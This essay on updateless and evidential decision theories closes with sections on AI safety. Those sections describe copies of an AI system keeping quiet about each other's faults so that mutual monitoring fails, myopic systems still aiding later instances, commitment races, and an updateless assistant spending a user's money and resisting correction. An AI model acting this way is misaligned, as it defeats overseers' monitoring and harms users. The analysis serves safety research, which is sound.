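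Even an updateful causal agent might take Left if she is unsure whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb and cares what happens to the real agent. If the agent's policy is to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb but the real agent almost never does. A thirder who expects to take Left should therefore be nearly certain that she is the simulation, and taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real agent's box. If she expects to take Right, both see a bomb, so her credence in being real is one half and she does better to take Right. Both policies are therefore ratifiable. MacAskill rules this reasoning out by making the agent certain of what each act would cause.

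He needs that certainty for a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option would yield should take the option that yields most. He answers the objection that no good Bayesian is ever certain of an empirical fact by saying that whatever belongs to an agent's evidence has a credence of 1, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. But updateless agents already violate Guaranteed Payoffs when they leave $1,000 beside a full box, pay the driver in the city or give Omega $100, and Bomb has the same structure with a much greater loss.

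A defender of updatelessness can compare the agent to a gambler who has lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one and now complains that the bet was foolish. On this view the bet was good, because any policy that saved the agent here would have cost her $100 in practically every other case. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already lost her stake, while the agent can still keep hers by taking Right. The agent is more like someone who has lost a bet that nobody can enforce and is deciding whether to honor it.

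Another defense is that the odds are too extreme for our intuitions to be reliable. Anyone who really saw the bomb while intending to take Left should suspect that someone had misinformed her about the predictor. With more ordinary odds, the updateless agent takes Right. If D is $10 million and the predictor errs once in 1,000 cases, for example, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10,000. She takes Left only if the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000. This makes updatelessness much less dangerous in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question of what she should do given that the error has happened.

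MacAskill's other objections concern dependence. For example, he imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country, and he thinks there is no deeper fact about whether they do. If he is right, it is indeterminate what an FDT agent controls. An updateless EDT agent can ignore this problem because she only needs to know how well her policy predicts the other events.

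### Doing well and choosing well

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects updateless verdicts even when the stakes are small. In his example, an agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on later blackmailers. He thinks she would be insane to refuse. She is already being blackmailed and cannot now avoid it, even though blackmailers tend to leave refusers alone.

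Schwarz distinguishes the agent's question from an engineer's. An engineer building an agent to get as much utility as possible over its lifetime has good reason to consider which situations the agent's dispositions will lead it into, but an agent already in a situation has to choose among the options there. To test decision theories, he suggests comparing how well agents who follow them do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face those problems. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he can't prove that his measure is the right one. Each side's preferred measure starts from the standpoint its own theory recommends, so neither side's results should persuade the other.

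Yudkowsky and Soares would limit the comparison to problems they call fair, where outcomes depend only on what an agent does or would do. Schwarz replies that decision theorists will also disagree about what "depend" means here. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on box contents that the agent can't affect.

Schwarz also thinks that an engineer could get many of the same benefits by changing what the agent wants, without making it choose from a prior. A CDT agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit is a poor target, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. This doesn't help a selfish agent in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such cases practically never arise.

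In the comments on his post, Schwarz discusses the objection that the agent can't be sure she is really being blackmailed. She may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably does if she would refuse. Schwarz answers that he is certain he is the real version of himself. If the objection worked, refusing would be rational for some updateful agents. But an updateless theory recommends refusing even when the agent knows that the threat is real, and the objection would not justify that.

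In Schwarz's case Procreation, an agent's choice depends on both the type of dependence it considers and whether it is updateless. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. Under FDT he has children, because if FDT recommended against it, his father might not have had him. An updateless EDT agent whose father followed the same theory would reason similarly. Updateful agents remain childless because they take their own existence as given. Updateless CDT agents also remain childless, because their policies can't affect their fathers' choices. Schwarz sees no sense, even a statistical one, in which FDT agents do better here.

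### Why should old credences matter now?

A simpler objection is that the agent is choosing from credences she no longer has. She once gave heads a probability of one half, but she now knows that the coin landed tails. People ordinarily stop acting on a belief when they learn that it was mistaken.

With Meacham's second formula for cohesive expected utility, an agent does not have to remember her initial credences. This shows how those credences could affect her choice, but not why they should. In counterfactual mugging, she still counts half of a $10,000 prize that she is sure she will not get.

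Because Meacham rests his theory on its intuitive verdicts, an unattractive verdict counts against it. Schmied points out that cohesive decision theory, like FDT, implies that burning to death in Bomb is rational. Someone who can't believe this might keep Meacham's advice to Eve but reject his general rule, especially since Eve learns nothing surprising between pieces of apple. Her trouble comes from deciding about each piece separately, and she could coordinate her decisions without giving weight to possibilities she has ruled out.

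### Are acts and policies different objects of evaluation?

Perhaps the two sides are evaluating different things. MacAskill notes that moral philosophers evaluate acts, motives, characters and rules, and that a theory can evaluate one of these in terms of another. A rule consequentialist judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so she may call an act right even though another act would do more good. MacAskill also distinguishes a standard of success from a method for achieving it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player does better by following maxims such as not bringing out the queen too early. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether FDT assesses acts, agents or decision procedures.

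This view is right that "taking Left is the best policy" and "taking Right is the best act" can both be true, but the agent in front of the bomb can take only one box. Anyone who adds that she ought to take Right has sided with the updateful theories. An updateless theorist also needs a further premise, because the value of a procedure doesn't by itself make it rational to follow that procedure when it recommends an inferior act. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments for such a premise, which infer from the benefits of a way of deliberating that it is rational to act on it, even against one's current preferences.

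The distinction also leaves open whether an agent should evaluate her options from her prior or from what she now knows, since she can evaluate policies while taking everything she has learned into account. Schmied makes this criticism of MacAskill's own proposal, "Global CDT", which Schmied describes as using CDT to evaluate dispositions and rules as well as acts. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, even the disposition to pay Omega looks like a loss, because the world where it would have earned her money isn't real.

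Another way to resist the proposed reconciliation is to deny that a decision problem consists only of an agent's beliefs and options at one moment. To compare theories fairly, we should be able to put a follower of each into the story and work out what happens. We can do this for transparent Newcomb, since the predictor can examine any agent and fill the box accordingly, but not for the smoking lesion, where the correlation between the lesion and smoking has to come from people who decide differently. By this standard, transparent Newcomb is a legitimate test, and dedicated one-boxers get the best average result.

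But this approach doesn't settle the matter, because predictors often consult the agent's decision procedure about situations that never occur. If we require her beliefs to be accurate even in those situations, an agent who seems to see tails must allow for the possibility that she exists only in Omega's imagination, and she might pay for ordinary updateful reasons. If we require accuracy only when her observations are real, she can be certain that the coin landed tails and still be part of a legitimate test. Updatelessness has a distinctive advantage only under this second requirement.

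One can also argue that, just as an animal's organs and habits mostly serve common purposes, good advice to a single agent shouldn't set her choices against one another. Judged before the toss, the selves who see heads and tails both do better if the one who sees tails pays. DiGiovanni would deny that a person's selves at different times have to cooperate. A milder response is that they may not share a purpose. If the agent cares only about how things go in the actual world, she learns what to care about when she learns which world is actual, and she can refuse Omega without working against herself.

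### Updatelessness as commitment

Schmied assigns updatelessness to "commitment theory" and lets the updateful theories define what is "rational". Everyone agrees that it is useful to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. Schmied suggests making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment will pay the driver and take Left in Bomb, while admitting that these acts are irrational by then. People already make small commitments of this kind, such as resolving in the evening to get up early. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment when facing a bomb is a psychological question.

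In a discussion on his site, Schmied says his preferred view is roughly updateless EDT. He offers commitment theory mainly as a version that people with ordinary views about rationality could accept, and doubts that it can ultimately avoid questions about whether unobserved possibilities are real.

In a comment on Schmied's post, Wei Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". He thinks one aim of the field is to find an account of rationality on which an agent should always do what is rational, and that it is premature to abandon that aim to make the conclusions easier to accept. Schmied answers that rationality could have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. This terminology may be harmless, but an agent still needs to know which part to follow when they conflict.

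Schmied also calls the great commitment tautologically good. It is trivially good to commit to acts that it would be good to commit to, but it isn't trivial which acts those are. If an agent judges them by her current beliefs, she has no reason to make the commitment cover a coin toss whose result she already knows. If she judges them by what she believed before the toss, she has already assumed that her earlier beliefs should govern her choice.

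### Advice for an agent who never committed

Defenders of updateless behavior therefore have at least four different reasons for it. These reasons have different implications for an agent who first hears of the problem when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails.

Wanting to keep commitments that benefit her would not give her a reason to pay, because she has made none and committing now would only cost her $100. If she had become updateless yesterday and Omega had made its prediction after that, she would pay.

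Alternatively, she may care about a counterpart who saw the coin land heads. This gives her a reason to pay if she thinks the counterpart's world exists and her choice is evidence about, or logically determines, what Omega predicts there. If both worlds have equal weight, she should pay as long as she values a dollar for her counterpart at more than one cent for herself. An ordinary CDT agent doesn't have this reason to pay, because her act has no effects in the other world.

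A CDT agent who suspects that she is Omega's simulation can have a reason to pay even without an earlier commitment, because paying might cause the prediction that wins the prize. This reason depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is simulated rather than real, and on whether the simulation shares her goals. An agent who wants paperclips has no causal reason to pay if Omega simulated a version of her that wants staplers.

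Finally, she may adopt UDT as a basic principle because she finds every updateful theory worse. Then she pays whether or not she has committed, if her prior probability of heads is high enough.

| Reason for acting as UDT recommends | Coin landed tails, no earlier commitment | Digit of pi already known to be even, no earlier commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping useful commitments | refuse | refuse |
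| Caring about the other world | pay, unless she reasons causally | refuse, unless she cares about impossible worlds |
| Possibly being a simulation | pay, given suitable credences and goals | unclear |
| Accepting UDT as basic | pay | depends on the prior |

In the digit case, no possible world contains a counterpart of the agent for whom the digit is odd. A simulator might still mislead a simulated agent about the digit, but the agent can't assume that this happens in every such case. Someone persuaded by one of the first three reasons should therefore not conclude that she has accepted updatelessness in general.

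### Which prior?

An agent who accepts updatelessness in general has to decide which credences to use. If she uses the first ones she ever had, her choices may depend on accidents of upbringing or design. Suppose a programmer carelessly gave an agent an initial credence of 0.5% that Omega's coin would land heads. By that prior, paying is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so she refuses, even if she has since learned that the coin was fair.

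Meacham would prefer the credences that the agent ought to have had with no evidence. This avoids the programmer's mistake, but there may be no single correct set, and the credences would have to cover everything she now knows about coins, predictors and people. If the prior gives too much weight to No-mega, which rewards people who would refuse Omega, she should refuse Omega.

A third candidate is the credences of an ideal observer. If she is ideal because she knows all the facts, she knows how the coin landed, and choosing from her credences would be more updateful than choosing from one's own. If she is only an ideal reasoner with no evidence, she will give each side of a fair coin one half but will know every digit of pi. An agent who used those credences would pay when Omega tosses a coin, but would need a logical prior to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi.

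The choice of prior can also cancel the effect of being updateless. Meacham's evidential agent takes both boxes if her initial credences already include their contents. Similarly, an agent takes Right if her prior already includes the bomb in Left.

A critic might say that such an agent still does badly when judged by the objective chances, for instance if the predictor uses a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Meacham answers that if she doesn't know the chances, the criticism merely exploits her ignorance. If she does know them, her credences violate the principle that credences should match known chances, so it is unsurprising that she can expect to do poorly by those chances. His answer constrains priors in one way, but many facts that an agent might include in or leave out of a prior have no known chances.

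### Between updating and not updating

An agent can update on some facts and not on others, which allows an unlimited range of positions between being fully updateful and fixing a policy before learning anything. One agent might ignore how coins land but take her own existence as given, which would spare her the misery in the Procreation problem. Another might fix her policy at age thirty, using everything she knew by then.

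Less updateful agents aren't averse to learning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who always acts as she would have precommitted to act doesn't assign negative value to information. She can learn whatever she likes, because her policy already determines how each discovery should affect her acts. If using a fact would help her in ordinary bets but hurt her in dealings with Omega, her policy can be to use it for the bets and ignore it with Omega.

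Continuing to choose from a prior is a good policy for an agent whose prior covers every relevant possibility. Most agents' priors don't, and agents with different priors will disagree about which discoveries should change their behavior. An updateless agent gets the highest expected utility by her own prior, but that is a weak reason to keep using it if it omitted something important. Agents who commit early to conflicting policies can also harm one another, a danger that matters most for AI systems.

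Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed open-minded updatelessness in 2023 to free the agent from commitments she made in ignorance. When she thinks of a new possibility, she revises her prior to include it, with the weight she would have given it at the start. She then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior. Evidence about possibilities she had already considered still doesn't change the prior.

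Suppose she decided to pay Omega before the idea of No-mega had occurred to her. When it does occur to her, she asks what probability she would have given to meeting No-mega instead of Omega. If that probability is above about 33%, she stops paying. Otherwise she keeps paying, even after she sees the coin land tails.

The distinction is harder to apply when she becomes aware of a possibility by observing it. If No-mega walks into the room, she learns both that such a being is conceivable and that it exists. An open-minded agent should let the first lesson change her prior but not the second, so she has to estimate what probability she would have given No-mega if she had thought of it without meeting it. She may find it hard to set aside what she now knows when she makes that estimate. Schmied doubts that the proposal succeeds. Even if it does, it corrects only for possibilities that the agent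 overlooked. If she considered No-mega at the start and gave it a foolish probability, she must still choose using that probability.

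## Do the two features bring different risks in AI systems?

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, or anyone who can predict them reliably. AI systems could meet both often, because developers can copy a system's code and other systems can inspect it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think an AI system's decision theory matters for safety. Evidential or logical dependence could let systems cooperate against the people who oversee them without communicating. Updatelessness could make a system stick to a threat or a demand after learning that it was a mistake.

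### Copies that check each other

Several proposals for keeping AI systems safe have the systems monitor one another. In one, called debate, two systems argue before a human judge, and each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such proposals rely on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither system can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two copies of a system review each other's work. Each must either report the faults it finds or keep quiet, and neither can see what the other does. The first number in each cell is the system's own reward.

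| | Copy keeps quiet | Copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps quiet | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| System reports | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a twin prisoner's dilemma. A CDT system reports, because reporting earns it 1 more whatever its copy does. EDT and FDT systems compare the 2 each gets if both keep quiet with the 1 each gets if both report, so they keep quiet and the overseers learn nothing. The EDT system does this even if it isn't updateless.

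The systems don't have to be exact copies either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) represents partial similarity by a number b, the probability that another agent would change its strategy in the same way as this one. If a system expects both to report and considers keeping quiet, its expected payoff from keeping quiet is 2 × b + 0 × (1 − b), which is more than the 1 it gets from reporting when b is above one half. The paper finds the same threshold in its own prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only symmetric equilibrium when b is above one half. When b is 0, the paper's definition of equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the systems must play whichever shared strategy is best for them.

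The overseers could repair the scheme by raising the reward for mutual reporting from 1 to 2.5. The systems would then do better if both reported than if both kept quiet, so CDT, EDT and FDT systems would all report. But this works only if the payoffs reflect all of the systems' goals. Replacing one copy with another company's model may not help much, because models trained on overlapping data can behave alike, as Kundu and colleagues note. They warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

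### Systems that care only about the present step

Developers could instead train a system to care only about the reward for its present step, hoping it would then have no reason to help later instances of itself. Non-causal dependence could defeat this approach too, because the system may choose as if it controlled all its instances.

For example, suppose a system cares only about its reward at the current step, and at every step it can give up 1 unit of reward to raise the reward at the next step by 3. A CDT system keeps the unit, because giving it up would benefit only a later instance. An EDT system that hasn't yet seen whether the previous instance gave up its unit treats its own choice as evidence of what that instance did. It expects 3 − 1 = 2 if it gives up the unit and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives up the unit.

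Updating limits the effect, because once the EDT system has seen that it received 3 units, it compares 2 with 3 and keeps its unit. An updateless EDT or FDT system still gives the unit up, because it judges the policy by what it knew before seeing what it had received. An updateless CDT system may also give it up, if its policy was in place early enough to affect what the previous instance did.

### Committing too early

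The main danger of updatelessness arises between systems that are not alike. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever of two such agents commits first can dictate terms to the other, so both have a reason to hurry. Committing "first" here mainly means committing before finding out, or working out, what the other agent will do, rather than committing at an earlier time.

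The game of chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two cars drive toward each other, and each driver wants the other to swerve. Suppose the drivers are AI systems that can read each other's policies before they set off. A "firm" system drives straight whatever it reads. A "flexible" system swerves if the other is firm, and two flexible systems both swerve. The table shows a system's payoffs.

| | Other system is flexible | Other system is firm |
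|---|---|---|
| This system is firm | 1 | −10 |
| This system is flexible | 0 | −1 |

Each system chooses its policy before reading the other's, and each is 95% confident that the other is flexible. Being firm then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and being flexible has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.05. Both choose to be firm, so they crash and each gets −10. Any system more than 90% confident that the other is flexible would make the same choice.

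If the systems update and nothing binds them to their policies, each can still avoid a crash. When it reads that the other won't swerve, it compares −10 for crashing with −1 for swerving, and swerves. An updateless system drives on, because it still judges its policy by a prior on which a crash was unlikely. When an updateless system meets an updateful one, it gets 1 and the updateful one gets −1, so the updateful system avoids crashes but is easy to exploit.

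Non-causal dependence can prevent the crash. If the two systems used EDT or FDT and knew that they would choose the same policy, each would compare −10 for both being firm with 0 for both being flexible, and choose to be flexible. The danger is greatest between systems that reason differently or don't realize how similar they are.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, and neither sets out to exploit anyone. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing gains fairly. When they meet years later, their resolutions commit them to war. Even an AI with good values could end up in such a fight. Kokotajlo adds that going updateless is like making many commitments at once, so a system that does it early takes on many risks it hasn't yet thought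 of.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems that see the danger may commit before they have thought enough. They would all gain if they all waited, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI can bind itself by altering its code, which makes extreme commitments easier and more credible, and that it may have less reason to care about its reputation. He holds these views tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

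### Does updatelessness solve bargaining?

In the game of chicken, the two systems came into conflict even though each followed the policy that was best by its own prior. This counts against some people's expectation that superintelligent systems will avoid such conflicts by being updateless. Updatelessness coordinates an agent with versions of itself that made different observations, because they share its prior and its goals, but it gives two agents with different priors no reason to choose compatible policies.

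Learning more doesn't remove the difficulty. A system that lets its act depend on what the other does can avoid a crash, but the other can then manipulate it. A system can also learn about the other by thinking about it, so it might commit early to avoid discovering that it ought to give in.

Greater intelligence may not help either, because the other systems may be more intelligent too. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable systems will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share for themselves.

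An updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because its policy can use whatever helps and ignore the rest. But the agent's prior determines which information the policy uses, and the prior may be wrong. In the game of chicken, the firm systems had no reason to avoid reading each other's policies, but their own policies had them drive straight whatever they read.

Another reply is to make the system updateless about observations but let it use the results of every calculation. It then has less reason to stop thinking, but it may still lose out to systems that commit before doing the same calculations.

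A system could also choose a better policy. Suppose that when it meets a firm opponent, it drives straight with probability p and otherwise swerves. The opponent then expects (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p, which is negative if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 10%, the opponent expects −0.1 from being firm, which is worse than the 0 it would get from being flexible. The system also does worse when it meets a firm opponent, expecting −1.9 instead of −1, but an opponent that foresees the policy has no reason to be firm. The policy fails to deter opponents that committed without considering it. It may also provoke systems with a different idea of fairness, which might treat it as bullying and punish it.

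*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) suggests that two AIs that can make credible commitments could each commit to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other has made the same commitment. This doesn't require non-causal dependence, because each AI responds to a commitment it can check. But the same ability would also let AIs commit to incompatible demands.

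### Acting on outcomes that did not happen

An updateless system can also act badly by its owner's standards when it has no rival. Suppose an assistant manages a user's money, and Omega asks it for $100 after the coin has landed tails. An updateless assistant may pay from the user's account because paying is part of the best policy by its prior, even though the assistant and the user both know she won't get the $10,000 prize. The user may reasonably want her money spent on the world she lives in.

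This could make such a system hard to correct. If the user shows the assistant that the coin landed tails, it will follow the policy it already had for that case. If its prior is poor, new evidence will change its behavior only in ways that were chosen using that prior.

### What each feature might protect against

Both features can also be useful. Non-causal dependence could help systems that work for different users. In a prisoner's dilemma between two similar assistants, CDT assistants leave both users worse off than EDT or FDT assistants would. Updatelessness can protect a system against extortion, because a blackmailer who can predict its refusal has little reason to threaten it.

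The table below shows how the features combine. The last column assumes that the system's prior favored being firm.

| | Checking a copy's work | Receiving a predictive blackmailer's demand | Meeting a firm opponent in chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | reports faults | pays | swerves |
| EDT | keeps quiet | pays | swerves |
| Updateless CDT | reports faults? | refuses? | drives straight |
| Updateless EDT and FDT | keeps quiet | refuses | drives straight |

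Where there is a question mark, the answer depends on whether the system's policy existed before the copying or the prediction. EDT does not stop copies from colluding, and it gives in to blackmail, so it has the main risk of non-causal dependence without the main protection that updatelessness provides.

In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Garrabrant said that people might prefer to build tools that are not updateless or do not identify with their algorithm. When copies of a system check each other, an EDT system keeps quiet about its copy's faults even if it thinks of itself as a single physical machine. A CDT system reports them, but if it can edit its own code, it has a causal reason to become updateless about future predictions. Anyone who wanted a tool without either feature would therefore also have to prevent this self-modification.

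It may also take deliberate effort to make a system reason causally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts evidential reasoning partly because current AI models learn to estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions. It also does so because evidential reasoning allows forms of cooperation that CDT does not. Overseers who rely on systems to check each other would consider this a drawback.

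### What tests of language models show

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to a later forum post, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that language models were more likely to take one box if they understood decision theory better or scored higher on general tests of ability. Those models are now old, but the questions have a successor in DTBench, a benchmark from Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about a model's own attitudes.

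The forum post repeats part of the exercise with models from early 2026 and reports one-boxing, smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and thirding in Sleeping Beauty. The first two answers fit FDT, but they also fit an EDT agent who accepts the tickle defense, or an updateless CDT agent whose policy came before the prediction. We therefore can't infer a model's view of dependence or updating from that combination. An updateful EDT agent who thirds accepts bets that lose money on average, but we can't tell from these answers whether a model would make such bets.

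Developers have begun to report similar measurements. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Kundu and colleagues, found that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a review of the model's system card, suggests that the score may instead reflect a different theory, and reports that Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT. One of the dataset's creators replied in the comments that EDT and FDT agree on almost all of the questions, so the trend fits both theories equally well.

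The same commenter said that a few questions do separate updateful EDT from updateless theories, using problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. Another comment covers 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, excluding those that also tested other attitudes. On 13 of them, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer, so disagreeing with EDT is not evidence of updatelessness. Only two clearly separate updateful EDT from the updateless theories, far too few to establish what the model prefers. The creators tentatively plan to add more questions of this kind and measure updatelessness separately.

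In principle, two familiar problems would be enough to separate the features.

| | Refuses in counterfactual mugging | Pays in counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Defects against its twin | CDT | updateless CDT |
| Cooperates with its twin | EDT or updateful FDT | updateless EDT or FDT |

Models have probably been trained on many discussions of both problems, so their answers may repeat those discussions. Answers to versions with unfamiliar stories and real consequences would be better evidence. A tester would also need to rule out other reasons for paying, such as the model assigning some probability to being inside Omega's simulation.

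A model's stated preference is even weaker evidence. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preference 100 times out of 100. The post's main experiment used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to train Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model, in games resembling the twin prisoner's dilemma. After training, its answers became somewhat more favorable to CDT. On 24 of DTBench's 130 attitude questions, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports.

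This may seem surprising, because twins who both cooperate do better than twins who both defect. One possible explanation is that the training sampled each twin's act separately and rewarded whichever acts earned more, and defecting earns more whatever the other twin does. Such training resembles the randomized experiment from which an agent could learn CDT. If this is the explanation, how developers train systems together could affect whether the systems later collude.

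Kundu and colleagues tested models' behavior rather than their stated views. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels.

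The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them cooperated out of self-interest. As the similarity score rose, up to 96% of the reasoning traces used the argument that similar players will choose alike, while few mentioned the players' joint welfare. This is some evidence of non-causal reasoning but not of updatelessness, because neither player observes anything that an updateless agent would ignore.

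Some of the cooperation had little basis in good evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores described as coming from random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence of how another player will choose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized these scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a similarity score may work merely as a persuasive label. They also found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players, so results for pairs may overstate the risk that large groups will collude.

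Agents can also collude by sending each other messages. When they can do this, their coordination is not evidence of non-causal cooperation, because CDT agents could coordinate in the same way.
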